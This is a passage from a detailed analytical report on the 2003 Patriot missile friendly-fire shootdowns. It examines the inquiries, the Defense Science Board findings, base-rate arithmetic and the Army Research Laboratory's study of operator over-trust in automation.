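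If the software had simply mislabelled the jet, the crew could have discovered the error by checking the track data, which would have shown an object flying at the speed of a jet. But a ghost of the kind Postol describes might have appeared to fly at the speed of a missile, and the check would then have strengthened the crew's mistaken belief.

### Whether anyone could have stopped the missiles

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. According to Hawley, the board found that the evidence available after the missiles launched was enough to justify terminating it. He considers this finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it was.

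The director had a way to stop the missiles, a "hold fire" command that, according to UPI, destroyed any missile already flying towards the chosen target. But White died within ten seconds of seeing the launches, and in that time the director would have had to notice that missiles had launched when the order had been only to prepare. Even then, the director had no reason to destroy them if the track still looked like an enemy missile heading for American troops.

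Another battery's behaviour gives the board's view some support. Riggs's sources said that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the label on the squadron commander's F/A-18 change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. This looks like a substantive decision, and it suggests that officers could sometimes use the data to spot a false label. But Alpha was farther from the apparent threat and had more time, and its officers were deciding whether to launch, whereas the tactical director would have had to reverse a launch that had already happened.

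Echo's own crew became much more sceptical after the shootdown. Riggs reports that on the following day its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command centre. The crew had authority to fire but did not trust the system enough to use it. (The Air Force later withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence.)

Hawley has the stronger argument about blame. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the director had only seconds to recognise an error that two batteries had apparently ruled out. But the public evidence does not support his claim that the board's hindsight bias was obvious, because the board may have known of a warning visible on the director's screen before the missiles hit. For a reprimand to be fair, the board would also have to show that the director had time to read the warning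 and act on it.

Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Her statement is consistent with Hawley's account, because a senior officer can reject a board's recommendation of a reprimand. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the investigation's findings, which delayed their release. The spokeswoman did not know the outcome of that review. White's father, who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

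### What remains secret or unrecorded

The full reports of the boards of inquiry were still classified when Hawley quoted from them in 2007. MIT Technology Review had asked the Army and Central Command about the shootdowns in 2005, and neither would comment beyond their official reports. White's widow sued Raytheon in 2007, arguing that it was liable for his death.

Releasing the reports might not answer every question. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in Echo's battalion was working that night, and soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down. Without recordings, investigators would have had to rely heavily on what operators remembered about a few seconds of an air battle. The investigators may never have been able to establish exactly what the director's screen showed after the launch, which is the evidence most needed to judge the proposed reprimand.

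The classified reports could more easily clarify what Central Command meant by violated procedures. A written rule on who could bring the launchers to ready status, and in which mode, would show whether commanders had understood that doing so could cause them to fire.

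## The Defense Science Board review and the arithmetic of friendly traffic

While each board of inquiry examined one shootdown, the Defense Science Board task force examined the whole 30-day campaign, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The task force could therefore consider whether the way Patriot operated had suited this war.

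### The task force and its findings

According to SpaceNews, Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the review of the friendly-fire incidents in June 2003. The Federal Register notice (2003) described a much wider job. The task force was to assess Patriot's logistics, doctrine, training, personnel management and performance in Iraq, and to draw lessons for the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which the Pentagon then planned as Patriot's successor. It worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and met in closed session.

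The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. In March 2005, the Board posted a summary on its website, dated that January, which contains about three pages of findings and recommendations.

The task force judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they had orders to defend, and none of the missiles caused damage or coalition deaths. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. This caution was sensible because the Pentagon had first claimed that Patriot worked almost perfectly in the 1991 Gulf War, but congressional auditors found strong evidence for only about nine per cent of the reported intercepts, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The missiles of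 2003 were easier targets in some ways, since they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991.

The task force was more guarded about the friendly-fire incidents. It said there was often too little data to establish their exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

One problem was Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly". The task force was not surprised, because Mode 4 had also done badly in many training exercises, but it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft. In a 2018 paper for the research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis, an analyst who had briefed the task force three times, listed the decision not to set up such corridors among the missed chances to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. Pilots did have routes of some kind, which White's e-mail called "airborne highways", but a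 route protects a pilot from Patriot only if the batteries take account of it.

The task force also found that the coalition's air defence systems shared too little information. It said the data links between Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships, and the ability to match their tracks, were "simply not there", although people tended to assume they were. Lewis gives an example from the night White died. An AWACS plane was tracking the two F/A-18s and reporting them as friendly, while Patriot classified them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with the AWACS tracks. Better computers or the operator might have made the connection, but according to Lewis the operator had not been monitoring the available information about the jets. Lewis blames training and doctrine that put little emphasis on doing so.

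The last shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy. The battery's procedures were "largely automatic" and its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but considered it a poor match for Iraq. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report had validated that the system performed as designed. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the task force's objection to the design itself.

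### More control and less predictable training

The task force recommended finding and fixing the faults in Mode 4, improving the shared picture of the air battle, and giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. It expected this last change to require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Army to keep Patriot in good order during the move to MEADS, which the Pentagon planned to complete around 2015.

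Hawley quotes two more specific, unclassified passages from the full report. They recommend moving Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy that would give operators "awareness and control of engagement processes", and training crews on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

The word "unbriefed" matters because a crew told to expect a false alarm will look for one. If instructors announce the false tracks beforehand, the exercise can test whether operators know the procedure for handling them, but not whether they would suspect a track that looked like all the others.

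The Army would have needed better simulators to run such exercises. Before the invasion, Riggs attended briefings where Raytheon's trainer said he could not get the system to reproduce the false missile tracks for training.

### Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. That rate makes the system sound very safe.

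But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles in the same period, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Hawley calls this rate unacceptable, and it prompted the general in charge of Fort Bliss to ask for the Army Research Laboratory's study.

One percentage is the chance that Patriot will shoot down a friendly aircraft on a given flight, which matters to a pilot, and the other is the chance that a target is friendly when the system prepares to fire, which matters to the crew. The second depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real missiles among everything in the sky. The task force put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

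If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles during the same month, with the same number of friendly sorties and the same error rate, it would still have shot down two friendly aircraft. Those two would have made up about 0.2 per cent of its 902 engagements.

| Scenario | Missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Ten times as many missiles | 90 | 2 | 2% |
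| A hundred times as many missiles | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but a crew that trusted every engagement would be wrong 0.2 per cent of the time in the bottom row and would have been wrong nearly 20 per cent of the time in Iraq.

Better software alone would probably not have closed this gap. With only nine missiles to engage, Patriot could have made no more than one error in about 450,000 sorties to bring the friendly share down to 1 per cent. Its actual error rate was 22 times higher.

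Whether a crew should stop to check depends on how many missiles the delay would let through. The friendly share can't settle this, because two aircraft are lost in every row. Suppose that checking would have saved both aircraft but let through one real missile in twenty. In Iraq, that would have meant about half a missile on average. With 900 missiles, it would have meant 45, any of which might have carried a chemical warhead. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but crews did have little time. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, they had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets.

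Trusting the software could therefore be the right policy in a mass missile attack but not in Iraq. Commanders did not know before the war how many missiles Iraq would fire, and their intelligence briefings predicted heavy attacks. They had a better idea once the war began. Boese reports that a military spokesperson said six Iraqi missiles had been destroyed by 24 March, nine days before White's death. Friendly aircraft were already flying more than a thousand sorties a day.

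### What the sum leaves out

The number of sorties is a crude measure of how much friendly traffic passed within range of Patriot radars. The most detailed count, in the US Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM – By The Numbers* (2003), lists 41,404 sorties. About two-fifths were by tankers and transport aircraft, some of which may never have come within range. The count excludes special operations flights and Army helicopters, some of which probably came within range.

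A fighter, on the other hand, might cross several batteries' sectors on its way out and again on its way home. The task force thought Patriot batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each of 60 batteries had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and two errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. (The number of batteries is uncertain. The task force reported up to 40 American and 22 allied units, while the U.S. Army counted 41 and 13.) The choice of unit changes the error rate enormously but does not affect the 18 per cent figure, which is calculated only from the 11 engagements.

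Eleven engagements, however, are too few to estimate the friendly share precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The error rate might also change in a bigger war. The Army command responsible for Patriot thought that electronic interference on the crowded battlefield might have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, and a mass missile attack could bring more radars and jammers into use.

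The 11 engagements may also be an undercount. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), an article on Military.com, quotes an air battle log from about 12 hours before the Tornado shootdown. A battery "auto engaged a spurious track", and the missile "fired before they could override". Nothing was there, so nobody was hurt. If this launch counts, 3 of 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, were mistakes. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* also gives three in 12, but for attacks on friendly targets. It probably counts the F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to, although the battery did not fire. The task force heard a briefing called "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 volleys, though some may have been repeat shots at the same target.

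Most false tracks led to no launch, and there is no public count of them. Riggs says they appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. If there were 200, and all of the 23 or more missiles that Iraq fired also appeared on Patriot screens, about nine in ten missile labels were false. In that case, a crew should have been much more suspicious of a new missile symbol than the 18 per cent figure implies.

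That estimate is very rough, since several batteries may have reported the same ghost. But it also suggests that crews were less credulous than the two shootdowns imply, because something prevented a launch nearly every time. Sometimes the track may have disappeared. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers at a battalion's operations centre concentrate on an apparent missile until a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The human intervention that saved the aircraft came from a contractor who knew something the soldiers did not.

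Official counts of enemy missiles also differ. The Army command's own history, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, records at least 23 Iraqi ballistic and cruise missiles. Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The history gives no official reason for the other nine, although it implies that at least three were heading somewhere harmless. Central Command had told Boese in April 2003 that crews did not fire at six missiles because of where they were going to land. The Air Force recorded 19 surface-to-surface launches, and Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Central Command officials had claimed at least 10 hits on 17 missiles fired at Kuwait.

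Counting 23 missiles instead of nine still gives about 1,800 friendly sorties per missile. But the larger count shows that Patriot units could hold fire when a missile threatened nothing they had to defend, which the 18 per cent figure does not reflect.

### What forty briefings could establish

The task force heard about 40 briefings at seven meetings, but did not run experiments or investigate the accidents itself. A retired Marine general and a member of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory co-chaired it, and most other members were consultants or came from defence companies. Its government adviser, Michael Eison, came from the Army office that ran missile defence programmes. He gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting, including one on the state of the friendly-fire investigations. Raytheon briefed the task force in December 2003.

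There is no sign that these connections softened the findings, which criticised the equipment and the training that came with it. The task force also heard from the Army's Inspector General, Air Force investigators and Central Command. But the published list of briefings includes none from the RAF, whose aircrew had died, and none with human factors in the title. The Army Research Laboratory began its study in the summer of 2004, when the task force was finishing or had finished. That makes it more impressive that the two groups reached similar conclusions, although both relied partly on the same official investigations.

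A panel like this is well placed to find problems that span several organisations. The RAF Board could establish that one Tornado's transponder had not replied, but the task force spent a whole day on IFF, heard from speakers from naval aviation and the National Security Agency, and could conclude that Mode 4 was failing much more widely.

The task force's case for more operator control is weaker. It proposed less automatic operation because that mode had suited conditions in Iraq poorly. The inference is reasonable, but the public summary cites no trial in which crews with more control shot down fewer friendly aircraft while still stopping the missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without adding much time. He may be right, but the article reports no measurements to support this.

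The two shootdowns give the proposal mixed support. Semi-automatic mode would have prevented the accidental launch at the F/A-18. But a rule requiring human approval would probably not have saved the Tornado, since an operator seems to have authorised that shot.

Lewis objects more broadly that human control of the final decision does not always prevent friendly fire, because people with full control also attack their own side. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the panel that marked friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were nearby. That answer led the pilots to decide that the orange objects were rockets, and they attacked, killing a British soldier.

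Cases like this prove that a human check can fail, but they don't show how often one would have caught Patriot's mistakes. Lewis would put more of the effort into earlier decisions, such as where to place batteries and how to route returning aircraft. Their advantage is that nobody has to make them in the seconds before a launch.

The task force expected future wars to be more demanding than Iraq, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at once. Crews would then have more tracks to check and less time for each, in the same conditions for which the task force thought automatic operation necessary. By the arithmetic above, the best amount of human checking would depend on how many missiles and friendly aircraft were in the sky, and someone would have to notice when those numbers had changed enough to call for more or less checking.

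## How Patriot crews became monitors: the Army Research Laboratory investigation

More human control helps only if the people in control are alert and able to judge what they see. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, doubted that Patriot operators had been either. In a 2004 email, he asked how to make them vigilant at the right moment and described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley, who explained to his director that Patriot crews had "shot down a couple of aircraft they shouldn't have". The director remarked that Hawley did not seem surprised.

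The study that followed became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. The team used published methods for case studies and for investigating human error, and gave Vane its first findings in October 2004. The team produced what Hawley calls a logic model, a chain of causes explaining in broad terms how the Patriot force came to be at risk of such errors. It did not reconstruct what each operator had done.

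Later commanders continued the project, which produced a series of reports. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reviewed research on people who supervise machines. One follow-up report covered system design. The same three authors dealt with training in another, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006). In 2007, Hawley and Mares turned the training findings into a guide for unit commanders, and Hawley set out the causal model.

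In the model, designers automated Patriot without considering what this left for people to do, and users did not learn enough about the software's known classification errors. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War then raised trust in the system. Training consisted largely of drills, and inexperienced soldiers held key posts. By 2003 operators were likely to accept the software's output.

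### Automatic mode, from Safeguard to Iraq

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable because Safeguard was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be no friendly jets to hit by mistake. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, where software has many more chances to misidentify something.

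Patriot's designers included an automatic mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies, but some people in the Army wanted it to be the normal mode. Early studies that Hawley worked on argued against using it on aircraft because the software was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

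In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for operators to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, but he criticizes the Army for continuing to rely on automatic mode after the war without asking how Patriot's operating environment differed from Safeguard's. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but no shootdown that would have forced the Army to examine those differences.

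By 1997 the Army was instructing battalions in its manual to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode, and Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot units did so successfully in both wars against Iraq. This doesn't establish which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in, because its software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile rather than a ballistic one.

Hawley's accounts differ on how gradual the change was. In 2007 he wrote that Patriot had moved from manual to supervisory control "by degrees" as engineers added automation over 25 years. In 2017 he emphasised that automatic mode had been there from the start and was a big jump from semi-automatic. Both can be true, since the equipment did become more complex, but much of the change was in crews' habits. Crews had automatic mode in 1984, when they were not supposed to use it, and were using it routinely by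 2003. A change of habit is easier to overlook than a new machine because it requires no purchase or testing.

### What the software left for people to do

Hawley's causal chain starts with "undisciplined automation," in which designers automate whatever they can and operators have to "take care of" the rest. He found that Patriot's developers paid little explicit attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. The most important of these tasks was catching tracks that the software had misclassified. The Army assumed that operators would do this but never tested that assumption.

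Hawley and colleagues borrow a ten-level scale of automation from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and it helps show how the choice of mode affects this task. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores people altogether. Patriot's semi-automatic mode roughly matches level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. Automatic mode roughly matches level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts.

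The two modes are only one level apart, but they give the operator very different jobs. In semi-automatic mode, the operator selects the target and presses the button, and can look at the track and think about it at each step. In automatic mode, an engagement can run from detection to launch without the operator doing either. Hawley calls the places where an operator can influence an engagement "decision leverage points". Automatic mode has few of them, so the operator becomes a monitor who has to watch every track, work out unprompted which one is wrong, and stop the engagement in time.

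Sheridan also lists five jobs that supervisors of automated systems usually keep: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. Patriot crews had to do most of their planning and instructing before a battle, by entering settings such as the criteria for recognising missiles, and few people understood those settings. American crews fought only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, so few crews had more than one to learn from. During a battle, crews were left mostly with monitoring, and occasionally intervened in the last seconds.

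### Why people are poor at catching the machine's errors

The psychologist James Reason described a "Catch-22" in monitoring automated systems, which Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence. Engineers automate a task because the machine can do it better than a person, then keep a person to notice when the machine is wrong. The person therefore has to do better than the machine in the cases that are hardest for the machine.

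Monitoring an automated system is difficult for several reasons. Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening. People who have not been handling a task also take longer to notice a problem and work out what to do. Their skills fade because an automated system gives them few chances to practise.

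Making the software more reliable can leave its operator less prepared for its mistakes. Suppose the software mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator sees ten tracks per shift. The operator will see an error about once every 100 shifts, and will have perhaps a minute to spot it after seeing hundreds of correct labels. If engineers halve the error rate, the operator will see an error about once every 200 shifts. There will be fewer errors to catch, but the operator may be less likely to catch each one.

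This example doesn't describe every Patriot crew in 2003. Echo Battery's soldiers already knew that the system produced false tracks, but they lacked a reliable way to tell them from real ones.

The Army also can't solve the problem simply by telling operators to distrust the software because, as Hawley notes, operators who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Operators therefore need to know which situations make the software unreliable, since a general warning that it is fallible doesn't tell them which track to doubt.

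### Known errors and misplaced confidence

Prewar tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct the problem, and information about it was not included in training or procedures. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that do not answer IFF.

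People can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance how it fails, according to research cited by Hawley and colleagues. A crew who knew that a descending jet could look like an anti-radiation missile would have had a reason to keep watching the Tornado. But Patriot's users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in the Gulf War strengthened this belief. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", similar to the one the RAF Board of Inquiry found. The Gulf War record was a poor basis for such trust, because even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence that the software could tell a missile from a friendly jet.

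### Drills, short courses and inexperienced crews

Patriot units taught air battles much as they taught soldiers to pack up a battery and set it up elsewhere, as a fixed series of steps. Hawley and colleagues divide the skills an operator needs into knowing the facts and rules, working out what to do, and knowing which buttons to press. They found that training covered the facts and the buttons but neglected judgement. Trainees learned what a missile symbol meant and how to engage the target, but got little practice in deciding whether the symbol was right.

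Crews who did well at such drills could reasonably conclude that they were ready for combat. To qualify, a crew had to pass the Army's Table VIII standard. Hawley and Mares report that experts often told the project team that this qualification was really a "learners permit". The Army's board of inquiry was harsher, calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews who had met only this "limited standard".

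The project also compared how long people took to qualify for similar jobs:

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted assistant | 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The American officers spent about four months on a Patriot course and as little as four more months learning on the job. The enlisted assistants' course lasted 19 weeks, but more than half of it dealt with maintenance. Israeli officers had usually started as enlisted operators, and they served on alert in crews of three officers. Anyone who failed one of the regular practical exams came off alert duty automatically. Hawley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that even entry-level expertise in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice,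 or about two years of full-time work.

These figures show that the US Army spent much less time preparing its operators, but they do not measure how much this affected performance. The American figures are estimates from conversations with experts after the war, and the Israeli total includes ordinary service in a unit. Israeli crews may have been better at spotting false labels, but the table cannot establish that because it contains no error rates. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either Israel or the air traffic control service had found the right length of training.

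Army personnel practices made the shortage of experience worse. Hawley found that the air defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery's control station and the battalion's command shelter. The Army had also reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 war. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he describes Patriot units as "very turbulent places" for personnel, where soldiers moved on before they could master the job. By contrast, many Army helicopter pilots were warrant officers, who could spend their whole careers becoming expert at flying.

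Some of the turnover Hawley observed came from the demands of two wars, so it may have been worse after the invasion than before it. His observations are therefore better evidence of a lasting weakness in the Army's personnel system than of conditions in the batteries that fired in 2003.

### "Uncritical acquiescence"

The last link in the causal model is the operators' reliance on the software. They might fail to monitor it, or might accept its recommendation without thinking. Hawley traces the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He does not put most of the blame on the operators, because they did what the Army had trained them to do.

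He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. This weakens the distinction between Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes. Semi-automatic mode requires an operator to press the button, but if the operator always presses it when a missile label appears, the label determines whether the battery fires.

The two shootdowns illustrate different parts of the model. An operator probably authorised the shot at the Tornado, so the culture of trust and the drills may help explain it. The history of automatic mode may have had little to do with that shot, but it matters more for the F/A-18, because the tactical director's mistake about the mode could not have led to a launch if the Army had kept to its 1984 guidance.

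The project defined control as effective when soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision about firing. "Uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendations does not count as effective control. Hawley and colleagues add that a decision to shoot or hold fire should rest on "conscious problem solving and discernment", and that the crew need an adequate picture of the situation and enough expertise to understand it. This definition is much clearer than the official requirement for "positive human control".

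It is also close to the idea of a substantive decision, but the emphasis on conscious thought is a problem. As Hawley and Mares explain, experts under time pressure seldom compare options. They recognise a familiar pattern and choose a response that has worked before, sometimes after quickly imagining how it would turn out. An expert might recognise a jet coming in to land almost immediately, without much conscious thought, and hold fire. That would still be a substantive decision if the expert would have fired at a track that moved like a missile.

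A drilled operator also responds to a pattern, but the pattern may be a single symbol on the screen. The two differ in what evidence could change their response, which might include the track's speed, its turns and reports from other units. The time they spend thinking is a poor guide to this difference.

Hawley became less confident that training could produce this kind of control. In 2004 his team had recommended both redesigning the operators' role and developing greater expertise. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and he thought reliable supervision was in many respects unreasonable to expect. If he is right, longer courses and better drills before the war would have helped, but perhaps not enough.

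### How strong the evidence is

The project's staff had unusually good access, reading classified documents from the boards of inquiry and watching crews at work. Hawley had known Patriot since before the Army fielded it. He also criticised his own profession, finding that human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for about 20 years without discussing the loss of effective control in their reports.

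Other evidence supports several parts of the model. The 1997 manual confirms that the Army had adopted automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the RAF Board and the Defense Science Board both found that crews had learned to trust the software. Outside researchers had similar general concerns, and Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, at MIT, listed the choice of automation level among ten supervisory-control challenges facing networked forces. Their list is only weak confirmation of the Army team's explanation, because the team relied heavily on Sheridan's earlier work.

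The evidence about the operators' state of mind is much weaker. Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation" when he requested the study, so the team began close to its eventual conclusion. Hawley also had expectations, having warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper and addressed the same subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994). In the Armed Forces Journal article, he recalled that the most surprising thing about the assessment was that "there really were no surprises".

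His earlier warning makes the explanation more credible in one way, because he did not invent it after the shootdowns to fit the facts. But it also gave him a reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he had been right. A stronger study would have looked for evidence against the model, for example by comparing crews who fired at false tracks with crews who held fire. The 2007 account includes neither such a comparison nor the number of people the team interviewed.

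Such a comparison might have complicated Hawley's view that the Patriot force had reached a point where the incidents were "almost inevitable". Alpha Battery's officers belonged to the same force but held their fire, and most false tracks led to no launch. The model explains why a mistake was likely somewhere in the force, but not why it happened in these batteries rather than others. Hawley concedes a similar point in his 2017 account, where he says that his field is very good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many.

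The reports also do not independently confirm one another, because they share a lead author and draw on the same investigation. Readers cannot check whether the quotations from the boards' classified reports are representative. The model is most convincing on doctrine and training, which other documents partly confirm, and least convincing on what the operators were thinking.

### Other explanations that remain possible

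The project left the details of the shootdowns to the boards of inquiry, so its findings do not rule out explanations based on IFF, airspace planning or software criteria. Some of these explanations would hold even if the whole causal model were correct.

A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado. A route home that avoided the Patriot batteries, or missile criteria that covered only the weapons Iraq was thought to have, might also have saved it. None of these changes would have required the same operators to become more vigilant or less trusting.

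Better training might have saved the Tornado too, if it had persuaded the Patriot crew to wait. In the F/A-18 case, a false radar track that moved like a ballistic missile could have misled even an expert.

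## Warnings on record before the war

Hawley found nothing surprising in the shootdowns, but that is easier to say after an accident, when knowing the details can make an earlier vague worry look like a precise prediction. Some warnings appear in documents from the 1980s and 1990s. Others appear only in interviews and reports from 2003 onwards, by people who already knew that Patriot had killed three airmen.

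### Friendly aircraft in tests and exercises

Patriot crews had been "shooting down" friendly aircraft in tests for about a decade. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, a 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons tests from 1994 to 2001, said the tests used real aircraft, with soldiers at the Patriot consoles. Only the missiles were simulated, and real ones would have brought down friendly planes.

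The military later confirmed that Patriot units had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a unit would have shot down a formation of four F-16s. A spokesperson for Joint Forces Command told Boese in April 2003 that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, and had made "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces" in April 2002. The 2002 engagements took place 11 months before the Tornado shootdown. Both events were probably exercises run by the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team, which tested how well the services could tell friend from enemy.

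None of these accounts gives the number of friendly flights, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also don't record how the crews or the software classified the aircraft. A crew can attack a friendly jet because it looks like an enemy jet or because the software has labelled it a missile. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, so a commander who knew about the exercises might reasonably have expected no such attacks there. Only a warning that the software could label a jet as a missile would have shown that withholding that role was not enough to protect friendly aircraft.

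Hawley gives no dates or error rates for the operational tests that revealed misclassified tracks, and he doesn't say which objects the software confused. Coyle's first comments after the shootdowns suggest that confusion between jets and missiles was not widely known. He told Boese that Patriot's radar was "excellent" and should be able to tell an airplane from a missile, though he was less sure that the software used the radar's information properly. Coyle had left office in 2001, but he had overseen seven years of testing and would probably have mentioned this error if he had known it well.

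The evidence about IFF was clearer. According to the Army's 2003 lessons-learned briefing, quoted in Government Executive, exercises and tests in Southwest Asia had shown that crews could positively identify too few aircraft. This was partly because so many units were sending IFF queries that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders. Adding more batteries and radars could therefore make friendly aircraft harder to identify. Coyle had also reported in 1995 that the services used different message formats and track-matching methods. This was a fairly specific warning of what happened on the night White died, when Patriot did not match its tracks with those of an AWACS plane that had identified the jets as friendly.

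Coyle blamed the lack of progress on priorities. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes him as saying that IFF had "not been seen as an important defense acquisition program" in the way that more expensive and visible projects were. The Pentagon did spend $3 billion on Patriot between the two wars, mostly to make it better at hitting ballistic missiles, and it judged the results by that standard. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (2003) reports that the new PAC-3 missile had gone through only four operational tests. Of seven PAC-3s, two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. Such tests measure whether a missile hits its target, but show little about whether the crew would have chosen the right target.

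The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in 2006 that the Army still had not done a required flight test against an anti-radiation missile target. The Army also lacked the simulators to test a battalion thoroughly with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. So before the war, the Army had little test evidence on how Patriot handled anti-radiation missiles, the kind of threat the system misclassified the Tornado as.

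### Close calls and false targets in 1991

As Hawley recalls, the near misses of the 1991 Gulf War came from classification and identification errors while Patriot was in automatic mode. He gives no dates, units or aircraft. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2004) reports, without citing a source, that tests of radar jammers led Patriot to prepare to fire on American aircraft until operators stopped it.

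Even if these stories are accurate, people in 1991 could have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The software had identified friendly aircraft as targets, which was alarming, but the operators had caught the error, which would have reassured anyone who already believed that a human check was enough.

Joseph Cirincione led a congressional investigation of Patriot after the 1991 war. According to CBS News, some Patriots in that war had fired at missiles that didn't exist. This is the closest early parallel to the loss of White's F/A-18, if Hawley is right that the crew were responding to a false track. Cirincione said in 2004 that "the very things we warned about came to pass in this war". He overstated the case, because his investigation was mainly about whether Patriot had hit Iraq's Scuds. No friendly aircraft was hit in 1991, so firing at false targets seemed wasteful rather than dangerous.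 There is no sign that the investigators considered the danger that an interceptor launched at nothing might home in on a real aircraft nearby.

Congress had a general warning about the risk to friendly aircraft. In *Who Goes There* (1993), its Office of Technology Assessment identified one case in which the danger of fratricide was the main constraint on tactics: the use of fighters and air defence missiles in the same area. In 2003, the coalition flew thousands of fighter sorties over and around some 60 Patriot batteries.

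### What psychologists had already published

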